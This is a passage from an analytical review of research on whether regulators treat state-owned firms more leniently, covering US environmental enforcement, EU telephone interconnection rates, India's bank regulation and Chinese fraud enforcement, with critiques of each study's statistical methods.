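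| Fu and colleagues | 317,587 systems of all kinds, 1988–2017 | Public worse | Private worse |
| Sorensen Montoya | City systems sold in four states | Fewer violations of all kinds and cleaner water after sale | Not separated from health violations |

*New data suggests regulated water companies deliver higher quality water*, an article in the trade magazine Water Finance & Management, reports that a 2018 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also linked private ownership to better compliance. The article is mainly about a follow-up analysis that the private water companies' association paid for.

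### Penalties

These compliance gaps do not show that regulators are lenient. Konisky and Teodoro tested for leniency by comparing how regulators responded to public and private facilities that had broken the rules in a given year. The table gives the odds that a public violator received each response, divided by the odds for a similar private violator, so 1 would mean equal treatment. These ratios and their ranges are calculated from Konisky and Teodoro's coefficients and standard errors.

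| Response | Public odds relative to private | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any punitive measure (air) | 0.99 | 0.81 to 1.20 |
| Financial penalty (air) | 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| Formal enforcement action (water) | 0.78 | 0.54 to 1.13 |

Only the gap in financial penalties is statistically significant. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules were about five percentage points less likely to be fined than private ones, or 20% less likely in relative terms. For punitive measures as a whole, which range from notices of violation to consent decrees, the difference is close to zero.

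Formal action on water includes citations, fines and administrative orders. Regulators took it against public utilities about three percentage points less often than against private ones (p = 0.18). If ownership made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 18% of the time. On the odds scale, the water gap is nearly as large as the one for fines, but much less certain.

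Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, a policy brief that presents a shorter version of this research, list the three enforcement gaps as 1%, 20% and 3% without indicating that two of them could be due to chance. The figures are also on different scales, since the 20% is relative and the 3% is a difference in percentage points.

The study's evidence of leniency is therefore limited to fines for air pollution. Regulators seem to have opened cases against public facilities as readily as against private ones but to have been more reluctant to fine them, as Konisky and Teodoro's theory predicts. But the breaches may also have differed in seriousness. The model accounts for whether a facility was a high-priority violator the year before, but not for how serious its latest breach was. It also covers only whether a regulator imposed a fine, not the size of the fine. Konisky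 and Teodoro do cite a 1999 study by Ringquist and Emmert, which found that courts impose lower civil penalties on government-owned violators.

The study provides weaker evidence on whether regulators look less thoroughly for breaches at public plants. Konisky and Teodoro use inspections only as a control in the air model, so they do not test whether inspectors visit public plants less often. They did try a simplified version of a method that estimates how many violations go undetected, and it gave similar results on compliance.

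### Whether near-complete data make significance matter less

Konisky and Teodoro still conclude that regulators are less likely to take formal action against public water utilities than against private ones. They discount the p-value of 0.18 for two reasons. First, their data include nearly every reported violation and enforcement action at nearly every facility they set out to study, so they are not generalizing from a sample to a larger population. Second, they say ownership predicted formal action more strongly than a utility's water source or the age of its system did.

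The second reason is weak. Neither water source nor age had a statistically significant effect, so doing better than them proves little. The coefficients for newer systems and public ownership were also equal to two decimal places, at −0.25.

The first reason deserves more attention because researchers often have data on a whole population. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, distinguish descriptive questions from causal ones. For example, whether public violators received formal action less often than private ones in 2010–2013 is a descriptive question. Complete data answer it with certainty, so the standard error should be zero. Whether the public utilities would have received formal action more often under private ownership is a causal question. The answer remains uncertain even with complete data, because nobody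 observes the same utility in the same year under both kinds of owner.

Suppose a country has only 20 violators, ten public and ten private, and its regulator has time to act against eight, which it picks at random. It might well pick three public violators and five private ones. Full records would establish with certainty that public violators were treated more leniently, even though ownership had no effect on the regulator's choices. Konisky and Teodoro's theory is about how ownership affects regulators, so they need to answer the causal question. Abadie and colleagues show that the usual standard errors tend to overstate the uncertainty, so the water result may be somewhat firmer than its p-value suggests, but it is still much weaker than the evidence on fines.

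The water data are also far from complete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used EPA audits of 14 states in 2009 to check what states report. *Drinking Water* (GAO, 2011) estimated that those states had failed to report or had misreported 26% of health violations and 84% of monitoring violations. Officials also told GAO that the data understated how often states had acted against violators. EPA stopped the audits for lack of money in 2010, the year Konisky and Teodoro's water data begin. GAO's recommendation to resume the audits was still open in April 2026.

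Konisky and Teodoro knew of the GAO report but assumed that the errors were unrelated to ownership. They added that any bias would probably hide violations by public utilities and so understate the compliance gap. That may be right for violations, but missing enforcement records are a separate problem. If states recorded their actions against city utilities less carefully, for example because they handled more of these cases informally, the data would make states look more lenient toward those utilities than they were.

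The ownership records contain errors. According to GAO's *Private Water Utilities*, EPA does not define the ownership types for the states that enter them, and it does not verify or correct the entries. This affects every study that uses the ownership field in EPA's database. Random errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so they may have hidden real differences between public and private utilities as well as adding noise.

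### When the regulator is not the owner

Most of the regulators in these studies don't own the facilities they regulate, which is an even larger problem for applying the findings to owner-regulators. Konisky and Teodoro list the public owners:

| Owner | Power plants | Hospitals | Water utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | 302 | 53 | 3,605 |
| State government | 23 | 84 | 41 |
| Federal government | 15 | 49 | 73 |
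| Tribal government | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Public-private partnership | – | – | 61 |

Local governments own 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water utilities. State agencies do most of the day-to-day enforcement, and EPA does some as well. These regulators mostly have no money at stake, so if they do fine public facilities less often, the reason is more likely to be political than financial. This doesn't show how a regulator with a financial stake would behave. Inspectors could face quite different pressures in a country where the national government both owns the power plants and runs the inspectorate.

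Hospitals are the exception, because states own 84 of the 186 public hospitals and the federal government owns 49. A state inspecting its own hospital comes close to an owner regulating its own facility. But the study does not separate state from federal enforcement, so it cannot isolate these cases.

Konisky and Teodoro broke down their results by level of government. For water, public utilities had worse compliance than private ones at every level. For air, local and federal facilities also had worse compliance than private ones, but tribal facilities did not, and state-owned facilities were not clearly worse. The enforcement results were mixed under both laws. They attribute the inconsistencies to small numbers, which is reasonable with only 107 state-owned power plants and hospitals.

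The result for state-owned facilities is still interesting because states do most of the inspecting. State hospitals may obey the law about as well as private ones, or state inspectors may record fewer minor breaches when another state agency is responsible, and either would produce the same figures.

### Sewage plants and federal facilities

Water pollution is another area where city owners and outside regulators can be compared. Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied large facilities under the Clean Water Act, which limits what they may discharge into rivers and lakes. According to the University of Kansas's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, their data cover 1,346 municipal sewage plants, 441 other government facilities and 728 private ones in six states from 1997 to 2016.

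The sewage plants exceeded their discharge limits more often than private facilities, but they also faced enforcement more often and were more diligent about reporting. The more frequent enforcement is the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro's theory predicts, but it may not mean that regulators are stricter with cities, because facilities with more violations would normally face more enforcement. Sewage plants are also hard to compare with factories because they have to treat whatever wastewater they receive. The other government facilities, which include hospitals and power plants, received less attention from regulators than private ones but had fewer discharge violations.

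Earnhart and Jacobson also found that enforcement against a government facility led to fewer violations there later, while enforcement against private facilities had no measurable effect. Konisky and Teodoro had argued that regulators hold back from penalizing public bodies partly because penalties work less well on them. If Earnhart and Jacobson's result holds more widely, regulators who spare public bodies are forgoing enforcement where it would reduce violations most.

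The closest match to an owner-regulator is an older study, Brown's (1994) doctoral thesis *Environmental regulatory enforcement*, which examined wastewater facilities that had broken the rules in 1990. It measured whether each facility faced any enforcement action, how many it faced, and how severe the toughest was. Public facilities in general received slightly less enforcement than private ones. The gap was much larger for federal facilities, which faced less frequent and less stringent enforcement. Federal offices were more active enforcers than the states, so general passivity by the federal regulator does not easily explain the lighter treatment of federal facilities.

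Legal limits on enforcement may explain much of the larger gap for federal facilities, though the gap also fits the idea that sharing an owner with the regulator makes leniency worse. According to EPA's *Overview of the Enforcement Process for Federal Facilities*, the agency generally cannot fine federal facilities or issue orders to them under the Clean Water Act. It also cannot sue them, because the Department of Justice holds that one federal agency may not take another to court. Instead, EPA sends a notice and negotiates an agreement that both agencies sign. If similar limits applied in 1990, federal polluters would have received milder treatment even from inspectors who wanted to be strict.

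That would still be leniency, but it would come from the rules rather than the inspectors' choices. Under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA can fine federal facilities and issue orders to them, and it says it treats them like private ones. The Justice Department's bar on lawsuits does not apply to states, tribes or citizens' groups, which can sue a federal polluter when EPA cannot.

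## Telephone regulation across Europe

Europe's telephone industry around 2000 is closer to having an owner-regulator than the utilities in the American studies, where regulators mostly had no financial stake in the firms they regulated. In eight of the European Union's 15 member countries, including France and Germany, the state still owned more than half of the main telephone company in 2000, while a national regulator decided what that company could charge its new rivals.

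A 1997 European directive required governments to separate telephone regulation from activities connected with ownership, but it let them keep their shares (Bortolotti, Cambini and colleagues, 2011, *Capital Structure and Regulation*). Two years later, the European Commission was still reporting concerns about Belgium, Finland, France, Ireland and Luxembourg, where the arrangements left room for the state's interests as an owner to influence regulation (Bortolotti, Cambini and Rondi, 2013, *Reluctant regulation*).

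### The price of completing a call

When a customer of a new telephone company calls someone still with the old monopoly, the new company carries the call part of the way and the old one completes it. The old monopoly charges an interconnection rate for this, usually per minute. The new company can't avoid paying, because at first nearly everyone its customers want to call is on the old network. Regulators therefore set or approve the rate.

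In an invented example, a newcomer sells calls at 3 cents a minute, spends 1.5 cents a minute on its own network and staff, and pays the old monopoly a regulated rate to complete its calls. Completing a call costs the old monopoly 0.6 cents a minute. If the regulator sets the rate at that cost, the newcomer keeps 0.9 cents a minute and can cut its prices. If the regulator sets it at 1.4 cents, the newcomer keeps only 0.1 cents, and the old monopoly earns a profit of 0.8 cents on every minute its rival sells. The higher rate also helps the old monopoly keep its own customers, since the newcomer cannot afford to undercut it by much.

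A regulator that sets a generous rate is being lenient in making the rules, not in enforcing them. This leniency is also easier to judge than a decision about a safety repair, because society has little reason to want a rate above cost. Most of what the old monopoly gains from such a rate comes from its rivals and their customers. But costs differ between countries, for example because lines are longer where people live far apart, so a high rate in a country with a state-owned telephone company is not enough to show favouritism.

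### Edwards and Waverman's estimates

Edwards and Waverman (2004), in *The Effects of Public Ownership & Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, tested whether regulators in the 15 EU countries set higher rates from 1997 to 2003 when the state owned more of the old monopoly. They also built a database of each country's regulatory institutions and scored the regulators on 12 formal features of independence to see whether legal protection from the government made a difference.

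Their main estimates concern the local rate, which applies when the newcomer hands over a call close to its destination. In the December 2004 version of the paper, the effect of ownership on this rate, in eurocents, works out as:

state's share of the company × (0.382 − 0.344 × number of formal features above the average)

The state's share runs from 0 to 1, so a fully state-owned company with an average regulator had a rate 0.382 cents higher than a private one would have had. Each extra formal feature reduced that advantage by 0.344 cents.

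| Regulator's formal features | Effect of full state ownership on the local rate (cents) |
|---|---|
| One fewer than average | +0.726 |
| Average | +0.382 |
| One more than average | +0.038 |
| Two more than average | −0.306 |

These are large effects. In the late 1990s the European Commission regarded local rates of up to about one cent a minute as good practice, so the advantage at average independence is more than a third of a reasonable rate. Edwards and Waverman reached the same two conclusions in their 2006 article: state ownership raised interconnection rates, and regulatory independence reduced the effect.

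The figures for independence are hard to take literally. They imply that a single legal provision, such as a fixed term of office, would remove nine-tenths of a state-owned company's advantage, and that two would leave it worse off than a private company. The formula also assumes that every provision has the same effect, however many others are in place. The safer conclusion is that, other things being equal, state-owned companies with weakly protected regulators had the highest rates.

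In the formula, the advantage is proportional to the state's share, as it would be if governments wanted the income. But a government that owns most of a telephone company probably also has closer ties to the company's managers and unions than one that owns a tenth of it, so the estimates can't separate the financial motive from the political one.

### Problems of cause and effect

Governments choose both how much of a company to keep and how independent to make its regulator, which complicates any comparison. A finance ministry that wanted a good price for its shares might keep the regulator weak until the sale. Ownership, weak regulation and high interconnection rates would then all result from the same plan, and a reader of the regression could mistake one for the cause of another.

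Economists often deal with this problem by using an instrument, a variable that is related to the suspect one but has no other connection with the outcome. Edwards and Waverman used an instrument based on each observation's rank on the suspect variable, such as the independence score, instead of its exact value.

Ranks help correct for measurement error, because a regulator whose true score is 7.4 may well keep the same rank if the researcher records a 7. They do much less to correct for a government's motives. A government that weakens its regulator to protect its telephone company lowers both the score and the rank, so the rank has the same bias as the score. A better instrument would be something that changed the regulator's independence for reasons unrelated to telephone prices, but such instruments are hard to find.

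Edwards and Waverman also tried country fixed effects, which, like the state effects in Konisky and Teodoro's model, compare only changes within each country. With them, the effect of independence remained, but the data could not separate the effect of ownership from the other lasting features of each country. If a state holds 60% of its telephone company throughout the period, for instance, nothing within that country shows what would have happened at 20%.

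The evidence that state ownership raises rates comes mainly from differences among only 15 countries. Seven years of data give up to 105 observations, but seven observations of Greece provide much less evidence about state ownership than observations of seven countries would. The result for regulatory independence has better support because it also appears within countries. But a government that strengthens its regulator is probably also opening the market in other ways, and those reforms could lower rates too.

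### Bauer's conflicting results

Johannes Bauer at first reached a different conclusion about independence. In a 2003 working paper, he compared countries in a single year and found that state ownership was associated with higher interconnection rates, while the regulator's independence made no measurable difference. This was weak evidence against Edwards and Waverman, because comparing a few countries in one year can easily miss an effect, particularly one that depends on a combination of ownership and independence.

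*Regulation and state ownership* (Bauer, 2005) found weak evidence that regulators set more favourable interconnection prices for wholly and partly state-owned telephone companies between 2000 and 2004. This advantage shrank as countries established more independent regulation, but competition was also growing in those years and may explain part of the decline.

Bauer also checked whether governments used their telephone companies for public purposes, such as serving remote customers, without paying them for it. If they did, a state-owned company's higher interconnection rate might simply cover the cost of that work. He found no clear evidence that state-owned companies bore more of these burdens than private ones, which makes this explanation less likely.

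### Independence on paper and in practice

An index of legal features can't show whether ministers call the regulator before a decision. Edwards and Waverman acknowledge that law and practice can differ, and give the example of Britain, where regulators were more independent in practice than their legal protections would suggest. Britain set up its telephone regulator in 1984, well before most of the rest of Europe, and the index would not capture an established habit of leaving the regulator alone.

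With 15 countries in the sample, the British case alone could also distort the estimate for ownership. The British state had no stake in BT, the former monopoly. If the British regulator was tough on BT because it was independent in ways the index does not capture, the regression would attribute some of that toughness to private ownership.

In other countries the error is probably in the opposite direction. Bortolotti and colleagues use the term "reluctant regulation" for a system in which the law gives decisions to an independent agency but the government still influences them. A government might do this to collect larger dividends without raising taxes, or to build up a national champion. Private shareholders in a partly state-owned company would also benefit, while customers would pay for it.

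*Regulatory quality and performance in EU Network Industries* compared how well EU regulators were designed with later performance in telecoms, gas and electricity, and found mostly no correlation. It looked at performance in general, not favours to state-owned firms, but the result is another sign that a well-designed statute may not accomplish very much.

### Debt as a way to win higher prices

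Private companies have their own ways of getting lenient treatment. A regulator does not want the only water company in a region to go bankrupt, so it may let a company with large debts charge higher prices. A company that expects this has a reason to borrow. Anglian Water, the largest water company in England and Wales, increased its debt from 7% of its funding in 1997 to 49% in 2005.

Bortolotti and colleagues (2011) looked for this pattern in 92 listed European utilities from 1994 to 2005. At privately controlled companies with independent regulators, higher debt helped predict higher regulated prices later, but higher prices did not predict more debt. At state-controlled companies, neither predicted the other. The private companies with independent regulators also tended to carry more debt.

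Bortolotti and colleagues' explanation is that a state-controlled company does not need debt as a bargaining tool, because the state is both its owner and its regulator. This fits the idea that such companies get good prices without using debt to bargain. But a regulator might also ignore a state-controlled company's debts because it expects the treasury to rescue the company, or the state might not want its company to push for higher prices. The study establishes the order in which debt and prices changed, but it does not show that state-controlled companies received higher prices than private ones.

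### What share prices suggest

In *Reluctant regulation*, Bortolotti and colleagues used stock market values to look for signs that regulators were favouring companies. If investors expect a regulator to be generous to a company, they should pay more for its shares. The study measures each company's value by its market-to-book ratio, which is its stock market value divided by the value in its accounts. The average was about 1.39. The study uses the same panel of firms as the earlier one, so it isn't independent confirmation.

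The model has roughly this form:

market-to-book ratio = a₁ × state's stake + a₂ × independent regulator + a₃ × stake × independent regulator + other characteristics + company effect + year effect

"Independent regulator" is 1 if a formally independent agency oversees the company, and 0 if a ministry or another part of the government does. The coefficient a₃ measures how much the effect of a state stake changes when such an agency exists, so a₁ + a₃ is the total effect of the stake under that agency. Bortolotti and colleagues estimated the model for 57 energy and telephone companies, then separately for countries with weak and strong checks on the government. They measured those checks with a World Bank index based on how many political actors can veto a decision.

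| Companies | Change in the stake's effect (a₃) | Effect under an independent agency (a₁ + a₃) |
|---|---|---|
| All 57 | 1.04* | 1.52* |
| All except British companies | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Weak checks on government | 0.80* | 0.28 |
| Weak checks, except British companies | 0.93* | 0.38* |
| Strong checks on government | −1.12* | −2.08* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Where checks on the government were weak, investors valued a state stake more once the country had a formally independent agency. A figure of 0.28 in the right-hand column means a 50% stake was associated with a ratio 0.14 higher, about a tenth of the average. Where checks were strong, a larger stake was associated with a lower value. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that governments with few constraints could still pressure the new agencies and that investors knew it. They argue that better management can't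 explain the pattern, because well-run state companies should be worth more under any political system.

Some of these results are fragile. The effect for the whole sample disappears when Bortolotti and colleagues leave out 12 British companies. That effect, 1.52, is also larger than the effect in either group of countries, which is odd because the whole sample combines the two groups. The result for countries with weak checks holds without the British companies. The group with strong checks contains only 22 companies.

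The sample also contains less evidence about politics than the number of companies suggests, because companies in the same country share a government and often a regulator. Bortolotti and colleagues allowed for correlation between observations of the same company or the same industry, but not between companies in the same country, so their margins of error are probably too narrow for a question about national institutions.

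Share prices also don't directly measure regulators' decisions. Investors might value a state stake because they expect the government to rescue the company in a crisis, and that expectation, too, could be stronger where a government can act without much opposition. Timing is another possible problem, because many countries set up telephone regulators in 1996 and 1997, shortly before a worldwide boom in telecoms shares. The model's year effects would not remove the effect of a boom that raised telephone companies' share prices more than those of energy companies.

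### The period before independent regulators

The results on share prices seem to contradict Edwards and Waverman, who found that regulators' independence reduced the advantage of state ownership. The findings may differ because Edwards and Waverman scored regulators on how many formal protections they had, while Bortolotti and colleagues asked only whether a formally independent agency existed.

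Before independent agencies existed, governments usually regulated their utilities through ministries and did not especially favor the companies' profits. They told utilities to keep prices low, employ people who might otherwise be out of work, and build infrastructure. In countries with weak checks on government and no independent agency, a larger state stake was associated with a lower market value. An owner that also regulates may therefore sacrifice its firm's profits to please voters, even though it shares in those profits.

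Creating an agency could make it harder for a minister to keep telephone calls cheap, because prices would follow a published method. If the minister could still influence the agency quietly, a higher rate might then be easier to arrange, since it would bring in dividends and the agency would take the blame for the price. Edwards and Waverman's result would apply at the next step, when stronger protections make this kind of influence harder too. No study here follows countries through all of these changes, so this is only a plausible way to fit the findings together.

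### Which protections matter most

Edwards and Waverman's total score can't show which of the 12 features mattered, because it weights them equally. Their effects would be difficult to separate even with a more flexible model, because governments often adopt several protections in one statute and the sample has only 15 countries. The evidence therefore gives little basis for deciding whether an overseer, such as a telephone regulator or the OpenAI Foundation, needs a separate budget more than fixed terms.

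The studies offer better clues about protections outside the regulator. Bauer concludes that appeals and reviews by competition authorities, along with independent regulation, help prevent state-owned companies from capturing their regulators. The share-price results also suggest that it matters whether other political bodies can stop a government from interfering. Both conclusions concern groups of institutions, and neither study isolates the effect of adding a single protection, such as a right of appeal.

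Appeals are likely to work especially well for interconnection rates. A newcomer that pays too much knows the exact rate, can compare it with rates in 14 other countries and has money to gain by complaining. By contrast, when a regulator lets its own government's firm delay a safety repair, the people at risk may not know, and no competitor has to pay for the delay.

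## State banks and state-controlled listed companies

Some of India's regulatory leniency toward state banks is written into law. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, supervises both state and private banks but has fewer powers over the state ones. The government is the state banks' main shareholder, and its Finance Ministry regulates them alongside the RBI. In 2018, state banks held more than two-thirds of the banking sector's deposits and assets.

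Urjit Patel, then governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), described the gap in its powers over state banks in a speech, *Banking Regulatory Powers Should Be Ownership Neutral* (2018). If a private bank was badly run, the RBI could remove its directors and managers, replace its whole board, force it to merge, revoke its licence or start its liquidation. The RBI had none of these powers over state banks, except that IDBI's articles let it dismiss that bank's chairman and managing director. State banks also did not need a licence from the RBI.

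State banks still had to follow many of the RBI's rules, including a regime called prompt corrective action, which restricts what weak banks may do. But Patel complained that the heads of state banks felt comfortable telling reporters that business would go on as usual under these restrictions. They knew that the government, not the RBI, decided whether they kept their jobs.

Patel wanted regulatory powers to be ownership-neutral, meaning that they apply equally to publicly and privately owned firms. He argued that criminal law, investors and regulators can all deter bank fraud, but that Indian criminal cases took too long to do so. Investors can discipline a private bank by withdrawing their money or refusing to supply more capital. They have less reason to watch a state bank, because they expect the government to cover its debts. A government that owns banks should therefore want the regulator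 to have stronger powers over them, to make up for the weaker pressure from investors. Indian law instead gave the regulator weaker powers over state banks. Patel suggested that this may have been because the government had nationalised the banks to control who received credit.

The government, as owner, could still dismiss the head of a state bank. Unlike the RBI, the OpenAI Foundation can remove the directors of the company it oversees. A strict owner might have disciplined the banks faster than the RBI could, but discipline depended on ministers who also had other uses for the banks.

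### The Punjab National Bank fraud

Patel gave his speech about a month after news broke of a large fraud at Punjab National Bank, India's second-largest state bank. The RBI had already identified the weakness the fraudsters exploited. In 2016 it had sent banks three circulars with precise instructions for fixing it, but Punjab National Bank had not followed them.

The case supports Patel's argument less than it might seem. The powers he said the RBI lacked did not include inspection, so their absence does not explain why the RBI learned only after the fraud that the bank had ignored its instructions. The threat of dismissal might have made the managers more careful, but that is hard to know. Patel was also defending the RBI against critics who thought it should have caught the fraud. He acknowledged that frauds had happened at public and private banks, and under regulators of varying quality.

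His figures for the whole sector do not show whether state banks are more prone to fraud either. Over five financial years, the annual number of frauds rose from 4,235 to 5,064 and the losses from 97.5 billion to 167.7 billion rupees, but these totals combine public and private banks. State banks held two-thirds of the deposits, so they would probably have had most of the frauds even if they were no more prone to fraud than private banks.

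The legal argument does not depend on the fraud. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank made the same criticism in 2017, before the fraud came to light.

### India's rules in 2025

Most of the restrictions were still in place at the start of 2025, according to the IMF's *India Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025). The RBI could remove directors whom a state bank's shareholders had elected, but not the other directors or senior officers. It also had limited power to vet board members in advance, replace boards or force mergers. The gap between its powers over private and state banks had widened in one respect, because it could now merge a failing private bank without first freezing the bank's business.

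The exemptions also extended beyond banks. India has about 9,500 non-bank finance companies, and the state owns several of the largest. The RBI applied less stringent rules to these state-owned lenders than to the top tier of private lenders. In particular, it exempted them from limits on large exposures, which cap how much a lender can have at stake with one borrower or group of borrowers.

This exemption was risky because defaults by large power and infrastructure companies had caused a banking crisis in 2016. Banks then reduced their direct lending to the power sector, while finance companies, especially large state-owned ones, greatly increased theirs. State-owned lenders were therefore taking on more of a known risk without the rule meant to limit it. The IMF credits the recent withdrawal of some exemptions with reducing this concentration since 2023. In insurance, the regulator could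 not remove the directors of the largest state-owned life insurer or appoint an administrator.

Giving the RBI equal powers over all banks would not solve the whole problem, because the government also has power over the RBI. It can issue directions to the RBI and dismiss its governor without giving a reason. The Finance Ministry also hears appeals against the RBI's supervisory decisions. It first overturned one in 2019, when it reversed the RBI's decision to revoke a small cooperative bank's licence. That bank was not state-owned in the way Punjab National Bank is, but the ministry could do the same for a bank the government owns.

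Indian officials told the IMF that state-owned lenders had been essential for economic development and for bringing poorer people into the financial system. They said they had never seen a regulator's goals conflict, and argued that regulators should be accountable because nobody elects them. That argument is a reasonable case for letting ministers set a regulator's goals, but a weaker one for letting them decide appeals when the government owns many of the banks. The IMF recommended that an independent agency decide appeals instead. The officials accepted many of the other recommendations and said they were working on tighter rules for state-owned finance companies.

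### Fraud and enforcement in China

The Indian evidence mostly concerns what the law allows a regulator to do, while research on China uses penalty records to study what regulators did. Central or local governments control about half of China's listed companies, and a government agency, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), punishes companies that publish false accounts.

Simple counts of these penalties give mixed results. Among state-owned firms, those with larger state stakes faced fewer enforcement actions for fraud, which might mean that the CSRC was protecting them. A March 2001 rule that strengthened the CSRC reduced this effect. Among privatised firms, however, those in which the state had kept more shares faced more enforcement actions.

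Neither pattern is enough to show how the CSRC treated state-owned firms, because a firm appears in the records only if it committed fraud and the regulator caught and punished it:

chance of a penalty = chance of fraud × chance that the regulator catches and punishes it

Suppose 30% of state-controlled firms publish false accounts and the regulator punishes one in ten of those offenders, while 12% of private firms do so and it punishes one in four. In both groups, 3% of firms receive a penalty. From the penalty records alone, the two groups would look equally honest and equally treated, even though state-controlled firms cheat more often and are less likely to be punished when they do.

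Researchers try to separate the two probabilities with a bivariate probit, a statistical model that estimates both at once from the cases that came to light. For this they need a factor that affects only one of the probabilities. A company's board structure, for example, might influence whether managers cheat, while unusual swings in its share price might attract investigators.

*Does the form of state ownership and political connections influence the incidence* (2024) applies this method to 21,848 annual observations of listed companies from 2007 to 2018. Regulators punished the company for false accounts in 832 of them. The state held an average of 7.0% of the shares in the punished cases and 9.3% in the others. In the model's estimates, companies with larger state stakes were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught. Both effects were associated with local governments.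 In companies that the central government controlled, a larger state stake was associated with less fraud.

In *Cheating in China*, Li, Makaew and Winton used the same type of model to study penalties from 1990 to 2010. They also found that the CSRC was less likely to catch fraud at companies with larger state stakes. But these companies had fewer recorded cases of false accounting overall, and even fewer cases of tunnelling, in which controlling shareholders take money from a company through deals with businesses connected to them.

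Both studies find that state ownership makes fraud less likely to be detected, but it is less clear whether it makes fraud more likely. The answer depends partly on which variables researchers use to predict fraud and which they use to predict detection. The 2024 study uses profits and debt only to predict detection, but Li and colleagues found that less profitable and more indebted companies were also more likely to commit fraud. If so, the 2024 study may attribute some differences in how often companies commit fraud to differences in how often they are caught.

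The 2024 study also uses the average state stake in a company's industry and province as an instrument, to try to rule out other explanations. But Li and colleagues found less fraud in industries that the government's five-year plans supported, and the state may well own more of those industries, so the average may be connected to fraud in ways other than through the company's own state stake.

Li and colleagues also found that companies with headquarters in the birthplace of the CSRC's chair or a vice chair were more likely to publish false accounts, but faced fewer enforcement actions because the CSRC was less likely to catch them. Here a regulator with a personal connection to companies, but no dividend at stake, seems to have been lenient, which is consistent with Konisky and Teodoro's political explanation. However, political connections did not always add to the benefits of state ownership.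 In the 2024 study, the effects of state ownership appeared only in companies whose chief executive and chair had no government background. The study suggests that politically connected managers avoid fraud because getting caught could end their careers.

### When owners punish fraud themselves

Some evidence suggests that the Chinese state is a strict owner. *State ownership and securities fraud*, which also uses bivariate probits, reports that companies with high state ownership were less likely than those with little or none to commit securities fraud, and more likely to dismiss their chief executives when fraud came to light. The proposed reason is that fraud at a state company embarrasses the Communist Party and can damage its legitimacy. Konisky and Teodoro's model leaves out this kind of political damage.

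These results conflict with the 2024 study on whether state ownership encourages fraud, but they are compatible with weaker detection of fraud at state companies. A regulator might be slow to investigate a state company, and the state might still dismiss its chief executive once the fraud became public.

Owners can also become stricter when they have more money at stake. Many large shareholders in Chinese companies, including the state, held shares that they could not trade on the stock exchange until a reform that began in 2005. Once their shares were tradable, they had more to lose from a fall in the share price. *CEO accountability for corporate fraud* found that the reform gave controlling shareholders of state-owned companies stronger incentives to replace managers who had committed fraud.

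Li and colleagues found less fraud at companies that had gone through the reform. The CSRC introduced the reform to groups of companies in stages, so the researchers could compare reformed companies with others still waiting, which gives stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. The drop in fraud was larger at companies that had made more loans to connected parties, where owners had more reason to watch the managers.

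This fits the earlier worked example, in which a stake makes an overseer stricter if the firm itself would bear most of the harm. Accounting fraud often harms a company's own shareholders, because managers use it to hide theft or poor results, and the share price may collapse when the truth comes out. A safety failure, though, can harm many people who own no shares. Making the state's shares more valuable to it might therefore encourage it to act against fraud without giving it the same reason to pay for safety.

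### Moving supervision closer to the banks

An overseer that is close to a firm may become too friendly with it, but may also learn more about it. *Subordinates in Charge* (Dessein, Gong and colleagues, 2025) studies both effects using a 2015 reform of Chinese bank supervision. Before the reform, city offices of the national banking regulator gathered most of the information about bank branches, while headquarters in Beijing had the final say on penalties. The reform let the city offices make their own decisions about local banks, while Beijing kept its role in supervising the 18 national banks.

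Dessein and colleagues compared the change in penalties at branches of local banks with the change at branches of national banks. This removes the effect of anything that changed for both groups, such as a nationwide crackdown. Their data cover 5,429 branches from 2010 to 2020. In an average year, regulators penalised about 11% of branches. The reform raised the chance of a penalty at local banks by 6.3 to 8.8 percentage points, or 57% to 80% of that average. *Local Bank Supervision* (Gong, Lambert and Wagner, 2023), an earlier version of the research, put the increase at 50% to 74%.

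Dessein and colleagues explain the increase with a model in which the city office knows more than Beijing but is somewhat more lenient. Before the reform, a city office that reported a moderate breach risked a harsher response from Beijing than it wanted, so it reported only serious cases. Once it could choose the penalty, it had no reason to hide moderate breaches and could punish them with small fines. A slightly lenient supervisor may therefore impose more penalties than a stricter one that depends on it for information. In the model, this holds only if the local supervisor is not too lenient.

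The fines fit this explanation. After the reform, the average fine at local banks fell by about 24% relative to national banks, and fines varied more in size. Dessein and colleagues argue that the average would have risen if supervisors had simply become stricter. But stricter supervisors would also lower the average if they started fining small breaches they used to ignore. Distance from Beijing is better evidence, since headquarters presumably knew less about faraway branches. The chance of a penalty rose by 9.4 percentage points in the most distant third of cities and by 7.7 in the nearest third, which suggests that better information played a part.

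The headline figures make the size of the overall effect look more certain than it is. When Dessein and colleagues controlled for banks' size, capital and other financial characteristics, the estimated increase fell to 2.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the average penalty rate. Adding these controls also removed 734 mostly small local banks from the data. The estimate may have fallen because the reform had most of its effect on these banks, or because the bank characteristics explain part of the original estimate.

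The reform also seems to have changed how banks behaved. Local banks charged listed companies about 0.3 percentage points more interest and made loans roughly 30% smaller than before, relative to national banks. Cities with more local banks had less credit relative to the size of their economies. This may have prevented some bad loans, but stricter supervision probably also deprived some sound businesses of credit.

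The reform changed how far the decision-makers were from the banks, but not who owned them. Many banks in both groups had state shareholders, and the result held when Dessein and colleagues left out the six large state-owned banks. The result therefore suggests that an overseer can benefit from being close to a firm, but it does not show that the overseer should own shares in the firm. Previous studies in the United States and the euro area mostly found that central supervisors were stricter than local ones. Dessein and colleagues point out that those local supervisors were independent of the central ones, whereas China's city offices answer to Beijing, which appoints their heads and can punish them for failing to do their jobs.

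### Local governments as bank shareholders

The same data include evidence on ownership, because provincial and city governments hold shares in some of the banks. These governments do not formally control the local supervisors but may be able to pressure them. For each bank, the researchers added up the stakes of any local governments among its three largest shareholders.

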